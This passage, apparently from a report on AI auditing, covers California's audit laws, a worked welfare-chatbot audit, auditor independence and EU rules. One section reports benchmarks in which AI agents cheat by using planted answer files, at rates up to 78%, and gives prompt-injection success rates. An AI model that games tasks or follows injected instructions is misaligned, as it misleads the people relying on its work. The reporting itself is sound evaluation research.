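- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate;
- whether the auditee has put in place and followed its own safety standards, where these are in scope;
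- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditors did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law.

The fifth item is the most useful. Under it, an auditor who asked for six months of conversations and received only one month's would have to report this. But the law does not require a failure rate, an interval, a severity or an estimate of how many people the problem affects. An auditor might satisfy it by writing "the chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice" and attaching the test files. The auditor also would not have to mention questions outside the agreed scope, such as appeals.

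The law covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of the chatbot's advice would count only if some state law made such a test necessary. The auditor must give the report to the auditee but doesn't have to publish it. Accountants can follow their profession's reporting standards instead, if the report addresses the same subjects.

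*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller list. Reports should state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models, by developers and outside bodies, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 1.25 for scope, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, before the embedded assessments, whose terms are much better documented.

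In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the publisher had left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting or the prompt. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A buyer who sees a single score therefore has good reason to ask whether anyone else has reproduced it.

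Official guidance deals mostly with running tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, and NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, goes further by asking developers to name the exact version they tested and to connect their conclusions about risk to the evidence. Auditors of a welfare chatbot could adopt both rules unchanged.

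### Repairing, checking and reusing

Before the supplier fixes anything, the welfare office could have the chatbot refer people to a caseworker whenever a message contains "pension" or another word on a list. This is cheap, but it protects only against errors triggered by words that someone has already noticed. Alternatively, a caseworker could check every discouraging answer. If the chatbot gives about 5,000 of these a year, 390 of them wrong, checking each for ten minutes would take about 830 hours, or roughly half of one caseworker's time. The wrong answers cost claimants about $700,000 a year, so the checks are worthwhile even if they catch only some of them.

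The supplier needs the transcripts as well as the 7.5% rate, because engineers can't tell from the rate alone what to fix. After the repair, the auditors should repeat the whole test, including the cases with ineligible people, in case the chatbot is now too likely to tell them they qualify.

The next auditors can reuse the 400 fact sheets, the scoring instructions and the practice answers on which the caseworkers disagreed, so that the office can compare the two audits and see whether the chatbot is improving. They should also add new cases, because an unchanged test would keep any gaps in the original, such as the lack of claimants who gave up before applying.

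A buyer comparing several products needs the same test run on each. If two chatbots answer the same 400 pairs of messages, the buyer can compare their answers case by case, as the auditors did with the two kinds of English. Few buyers can pay for this, so most rely on public comparisons.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks of AI agents' behaviour. One measures how often agents cheat, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates across 25 scenarios. A useful comparison is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in September. *CheatBench* gave agents hard tasks in ten categories and planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer.

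| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) | 47% (GPT-6) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom but not to rank agents with similar scores. If every scenario counts equally, an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so the gap between Astra and Opus could come from a single scenario. The gap between Opus and Grok must involve at least 12. The scenarios weren't chosen at random, but even if they had been, an agent that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in up to about 11% of similar situations.

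Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in both tests, but the tests ranked the last two in opposite orders. Astra's figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, or the tracker's scenarios may include fewer of the situations in which Astra cheats. Running both versions on the same test would show which explanation is right.

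An overall rate also hides differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra never cheated on CheatBench's software tasks but always did on its tedious calculations, so a software company and an accountant should draw opposite conclusions about it. Small changes in wording can also affect the rate. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask the agent to show its ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. The researchers warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

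A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that deployers can sometimes reduce cheating with instructions such as "Do your own work". In the benchmark's results, such reminders often helped but did not reliably prevent cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with one of them. Deployers should test an instruction before relying on it.

The best model also depends on the risk. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time and against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Neither test measures whether a chatbot understands the word "pension", so the welfare office could use them at most to draw up a shortlist.

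Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan sells security services to the companies it ranks, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

### Insurers and courts

An insurer would use the finding to estimate the cost of claims. If 1 in 20 of the 390 people wrongly discouraged each year discovered the mistake and won back $1,800, the supplier or the office would owe about $35,000 a year, before legal fees. The insurer could repeat the calculation with the upper end of the interval, and might make cover conditional on the caseworker check.

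In California, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the state's law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law doesn't require anyone to have an audit, and a company isn't liable just for failing to meet one of the standards.

Earlier drafts would have given companies much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that granted civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. An earlier summary of the bill instead describes a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to rebut. Either would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but immunity would have left people without a remedy when they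 were harmed by a fault the audit missed. The enacted rule better fits what an audit can show, because 400 test cases can make a claim about a chatbot more or less plausible but can't prove that it treated a particular claimant properly.

According to the law firm summary published by Mondaq, the wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a company. If the supplier received the finding above in November and repaired the chatbot in December, the report would help show that it had acted responsibly. But if it did nothing and a claimant lost her benefit in June, the report would show that the supplier had known about the fault for seven months.

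This gives auditees a reason to prefer vague reports, or no report at all. AB 1405 limits vagueness somewhat by requiring auditors to document the basis of their results and keep the documents for at least ten years. A company can still avoid an awkward finding by not commissioning an audit.

### Whether findings change anything

The best evidence that audit findings can lead companies to change their products comes from face analysis. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products that had done badly in *Gender Shades*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

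| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same measure, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos had high error rates, which suggests that the whole industry had not been improving at the same pace and that being named in the first audit made a difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured those two products in 2017 and they might have started out worse. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the original photographs, so the named companies' products may have improved less on other faces.

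New York City's experience is much less encouraging. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use automated tools to choose among job applicants to have the tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that applicants are supposed to see. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. But the law covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or breaking the law.

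Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's complaints line also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

Several differences could explain why the face-analysis audit worked better. Raji and Buolamwini named competing products in one public comparison, and the companies' customers and the press noticed. New York's summaries are scattered across employers' websites, where few people have a reason to compare them, and employers don't have to stop using a tool that does badly. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime,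 partly because it left key terms unclear and auditors had trouble getting data.

A finding can also have no effect because nobody reads it. Reuel and colleagues note that developers and evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards and found that writers left the limitations and evaluation sections empty far more often than the training section. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose moderately. This doesn't show that anyone read about the limitations, since a fuller page may simply have looked more trustworthy.

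Karen Boyd (2021) watched 23 engineers work on a task with an ethically problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them its datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and people who know they are being watched may read more carefully. Still, it suggests that readers will use a warning they see while making a decision. For the benefits chatbot, that means putting the warning on the screen as well as in a report on the office's website. A line under the text box could read, "If someone pays you money to support your child, please call it child maintenance." The warning should not replace the repair, because some claimants will overlook it.

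### When a finding expires

The finding about the chatbot describes the 1 October release. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors state "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should no longer rely on the results. Their examples are substantial further training and changes in the system's components or in how people use it. The auditors could list these changes in advance, along with the work each would require.

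| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or replaces the model | The failure rates | All 800 messages |
| The office rewrites the instructions or changes the search tool | The failure rates and their causes | Some exploration by hand, then the messages |
| The benefit rules change | The correct answers | A caseworker's check of each case, then the messages |
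| The office opens the chatbot to people asking for relatives | The list of risks | Interviews and the ethical matrix |
| Complaints rise, or weekly monitoring raises an alarm | Possibly nothing | A reading of recent conversations, to decide whether to do more |

A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, since some changes go unnoticed, but it isn't enough. Under New York's one-year rule, an audit can remain formally valid long after the supplier has replaced the model. Comparative findings go out of date even faster. Three months after *CheatBench* appeared, Gray Swan was already testing the successors of two of the models it covered.

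Repeating the full test after each minor update would cost too much. The office could instead rerun only the cases that failed before and the ambiguous words that the auditors found by hand. If these pass, the known faults have probably not returned. This smaller test can't reveal new faults, so the office should still run the full test at least once a year.

An expired finding is still true of the version the auditors tested. A claimant whom the chatbot discouraged in November needs to know how it behaved in November, even if the supplier fixed it in December. The office should therefore keep old reports and record when each version was in use.

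### Attackers and training to the test

Publishing a finding can help attackers if they could gain from the fault. Nobody gains from knowing that the chatbot misreads "pension", and claimants who know it can protect themselves. If the auditors had instead found the wording that gets the chatbot to explain how to hide savings, they could publish that the fault exists and how serious it is, and give the exact wording only to the supplier and the office.

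Readers then need some assurance that the withheld evidence supports the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the public report. Auditors can also show the company their findings before publishing, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their first face-analysis audit. Complete secrecy would protect people less than it seems to, because attackers can probe products without audit reports.

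The other objection is that developers will train their models on published tests. Auditors can check for this by keeping some tests private. Suppose they gave the supplier 200 of the 400 second-language messages and kept the other 200. Before the repair, the chatbot failed on 15 in each half. Afterwards, it fails on 3 of the messages the supplier has seen, an 80% reduction, but on 13 of those it hasn't. A difference this large between the halves would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the supplier has probably fixed the examples and left most of the underlying fault in place.

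Evaluators already use this defence. NAAIMES advises them to keep questions or answers private. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Outsiders can't check whether hidden test cases are fair. A caseworker who could read all 400 fact sheets might notice that the answer key was wrong about one of them. The auditors can publish their method, the scoring instructions and a sample of the cases, and let a second team inspect the rest. They can also publish a hash of the hidden cases, to prove later that they haven't altered the cases. When they replace the hidden cases for the next audit, they can release the old ones in full.

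## Who pays the auditor and who can be trusted to audit

Readers who can't see some of an audit's test cases or evidence have to trust the auditors' account of them. They have less reason to trust it if the organisation being audited can influence the auditors, which it can do without asking anyone to lie.

### How auditors lose their independence

The most familiar problem is that auditors are often paid by the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans they wanted to sell. If someone at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The ratings did not match the real risks.

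An auditor may have other business with the auditee that is worth more than the audit. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if the two fell out, though this doesn't show that it will go easy on Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

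Auditors who take no money still need the company they audit to give them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. One proposed safeguard is to give several groups the same access, so that a company can't silence criticism by dropping one of them. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. An auditor who will have to leave anyway has less to gain from pleasing the company, but a replacement will need time to learn how the company works.

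An auditee can also narrow the questions an auditor investigates. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts that rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing a human rights assessment the company had commissioned of its role in India. OpenAI can choose both the questions and the people. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. Even if auditors publish an audit's scope, only someone with authority over the company can make it accept a wider one.

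A company that pays for an evaluation can also control what evaluators disclose about themselves. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research group Epoch AI, under a contract that barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions and had only verbally promised not to train on them. The secrecy doesn't show that the score was wrong, and Epoch had kept some problems back, so it could still test the model independently. But readers of the announcement couldn't take OpenAI's funding and access into account. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have since called for evaluators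 to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The last problem is that people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and auditors may own shares in those companies. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and auditors who hope to make the same move may avoid offending a future employer. Since 2002, US law has barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief financial or accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. AI auditors often come from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may still own shares that they can't yet sell. If an auditor held $400,000 of shares in the benefits chatbot's supplier and her report cut the share price by 5%, she would lose $20,000. Disclosing the shares would help readers, but giving the audit to someone else would be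 safer.

### Was the Hugging Face investigation independent?

Critics of METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI argue that it wasn't independent, because both organisations need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents and to keep using its models for free. They say OpenAI got credit for inviting outsiders without submitting to real scrutiny. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation.

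The investigators themselves disclosed most of the facts behind this criticism and stated that they took no payment from OpenAI, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* records. METR also said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. This answers the suspicion that OpenAI edited the findings, if readers trust METR's judgement of what was important.

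The report embarrassed OpenAI, which is evidence that the investigators did not soften what they saw, but this doesn't answer the objection about scope. The investigation was independent in its funding and judgements, but OpenAI decided which week the investigators would see, so it could limit the damage even if they softened nothing. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the full two months in less depth, so the public has only the company's account of most of the episode.

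### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Governments could license private auditors and let developers choose among them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2023, arguing that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Under their scheme, the government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving them. A regulator whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence.

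Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, makes a similar case for what he calls independent verification organisations. He argues that they could "insulate the facts" about a model from the "coercive choices" of politics. Technical specialists would assess a model's risk, and officials would still decide how much risk to accept. Developers could choose to be verified, and those that passed would gain partial protection from lawsuits. According to Scholl, Fathom's version does not give the private regulator the power it has in Hadfield and Clark's to impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client.

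Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects that competition would reward lenient auditors. The government also certified the credit rating agencies, but an agency that refused to give banks the ratings they wanted would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and too small to threaten its survival. More recently, the accountants for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

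An auditor can profit from hiding a fault even if it risks a fine. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from the benefits chatbot's supplier and would lose the contract by reporting the fault with "pension". Staying silent for five years would earn it $500,000. If there is a 10% chance that someone traces the harm back to the auditor, and the fine is $745,000, the expected penalty is $74,500. The fine would have to exceed $5 million, or the chance of detection about 67%, for reporting the fault to be more profitable. Many auditors would report it anyway, but those who didn't would find it easier to keep clients.

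Buyers don't necessarily demand stricter audits. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because she could lose the building in a fire. But Scholl argues that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient auditor because other people would bear much of the harm. For example, when the welfare office's chatbot discourages an eligible claimant, the claimant loses the $1,800, not the office.

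Officials could remove auditors' incentive to please clients by assigning them at random, but Scholl thinks this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. Officials could keep that competition by testing auditors on models with planted faults and assigning more work to those who find the most. Auditors would then compete to detect faults, although they might become better at finding planted faults than accidental ones.

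Experimental evidence suggests that assigning auditors can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model would undermine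 its developers.

### Other ways to pay and choose auditors

The main alternatives differ in who pays, who chooses the auditor and what could go wrong.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, jointly | The fund's managers | Developers may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A public body | A new government can cut the budget |
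| Assigned auditors | Usually the developer, at a set fee | State officials | Officials need enough good auditors to choose from |
| Government inspectors | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The government | Agencies struggle to match the industry's salaries |

Koivula and Tlaie have made the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling money, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Companies would no longer pay assessors directly, but a company could still limit what the assessors saw unless a law or contract gave the assessors a right of access.

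Inspectors would have that right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and recovers most of its budget from industry fees. The companies pay but can't choose the inspector. Governments could also use a compulsory levy to fund private auditors and assign them to companies, which would deal with the conflict of interest without requiring the state to employ every specialist. But state control would make auditors dependent on the state. Scholl doubts that any institution can keep facts out of politics, and points out that vaccines became a political issue even though they are safe. Auditors should therefore be able to publish without officials' approval too.

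### California's rules

California adopted parts of the licensing model in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Nine days later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought two of the deadlines forward.

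| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Under AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the auditee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee until they have finished. An earlier draft would have made them wait another 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's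 independence rules instead. An auditor who breaks the law can lose its registration. Auditors' employees are protected from retaliation if they report misconduct.

Both laws let the audited party pay the auditor. SB 813 allows verification organisations to charge market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to the text in CalMatters. An earlier version excluded organisations with any financial dependence on the party they assess. The enacted version excludes those with operational or management dependence and directs the state to consider whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement. An auditor with a single large client might therefore qualify, depending on the criteria the state publishes in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026).

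Neither law requires an audit, so a company can avoid the independence rules by not commissioning an audit that they cover. Registration is not a mark of quality, and the register must carry a prominent notice that the state does not endorse the listed auditors.

A state report published on 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends going much further. Licensed organisations would continuously assess the largest developers, and state regulators would receive their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licences of auditors who weren't independent enough and would consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Hadfield was one of the panel's four outside experts. The recommendations need legislation,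 and an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

Other states have considered their own requirements. By September, Illinois had a bill that would have a third party report each year on whether developers were following their own safety frameworks. A Massachusetts senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. The public would learn more from the Massachusetts approach, because a company can fully comply with a safety framework that is weak.

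### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not generally require outside audits. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, check their own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as certain medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, is therefore too broad in saying that AI for high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for social benefits, must undergo an external "conformity assessment". Even if the benefits chatbot counted as high-risk, its supplier could complete the assessment without a third party.

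The Act's Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models. It makes an exception if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

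### Too few auditors

The Code's second exception matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. Wiblin said in December 2026 that there were not yet enough to audit every leading AI company in depth. Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge needed, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes teams that combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, non-profits and universities.

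METR's example shows how few people do this work. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. According to The Decoder, it has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Yet only three people carried out the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's team at Anthropic has six.

The budget of AVERI, a think tank that doesn't conduct audits, gives a rough idea of the cost. AVERI wants $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year. Even a $10 million contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pay for three such teams for a year. Industry money could expand auditing quickly if there were people to hire, but new auditors need time to learn the work.

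The shortage is less severe for ordinary products. The welfare office's audit needs caseworkers, claimants, an interviewer and a statistician, not specialists in the internals of neural networks. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that a proper evaluation may need experts in subjects from privacy to mental health.

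### Auditing without permission

Journalists and academics can avoid most conflicts of interest by testing a public product without asking the company. But an auditor who poses as a claimant or sends thousands of automated messages may break the product's terms of service, which gives the company grounds to close her account or sue her. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had collected data without authorisation.

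In the United States, auditors have also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 article proposed audits of internet platforms, and other researchers challenged the law in court. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a website's terms of service did not violate the Act. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and companies can still sue for breach of contract.

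The threat of losing an account may deter more research than the threat of prosecution. A 2025 report commissioned by Newsom said AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The report implicitly called for a "safe harbor", and so did many speakers at a 2024 workshop summarised by Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Signatories to the EU's Code promise not to retaliate with lawsuits or account suspensions against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

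Companies reasonably fear that criminals would call themselves researchers. Conditions like these can reduce that risk, and so can requiring researchers to report dangerous faults privately first. At the workshop, however, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it isn't always clear whom to tell. A fault in a model offered through an API also affects every company whose product uses that model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinating such reports, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities.

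### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit to make a product or company look safer or more law-abiding than it is. The German Marshall Fund compares it to greenwashing, in which a company claims environmental credit for trivial steps. For example, Google submitted an outside privacy assessment to the US Federal Trade Commission that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts had ruled against Google in several cases, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so the company can pass by setting easy ones.

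Honest auditors can't always stop a company from taking credit it hasn't earned. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors published a harsh 89-page report two years later. The company called their findings "the beginning of the journey" but said it would not make every change they proposed, and it was under no obligation to do so.

Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law often do the minimum, and that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The remedy is for the law to set a demanding minimum. If a law required only "an independent audit", the welfare office could commission a test of 400 fluent messages, report a 3% failure rate and advertise its chatbot as independently audited. That would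 be much harder if the law also required the office to test second-language messages, publish the result and explain publicly why it had rejected any of the auditors' recommendations.
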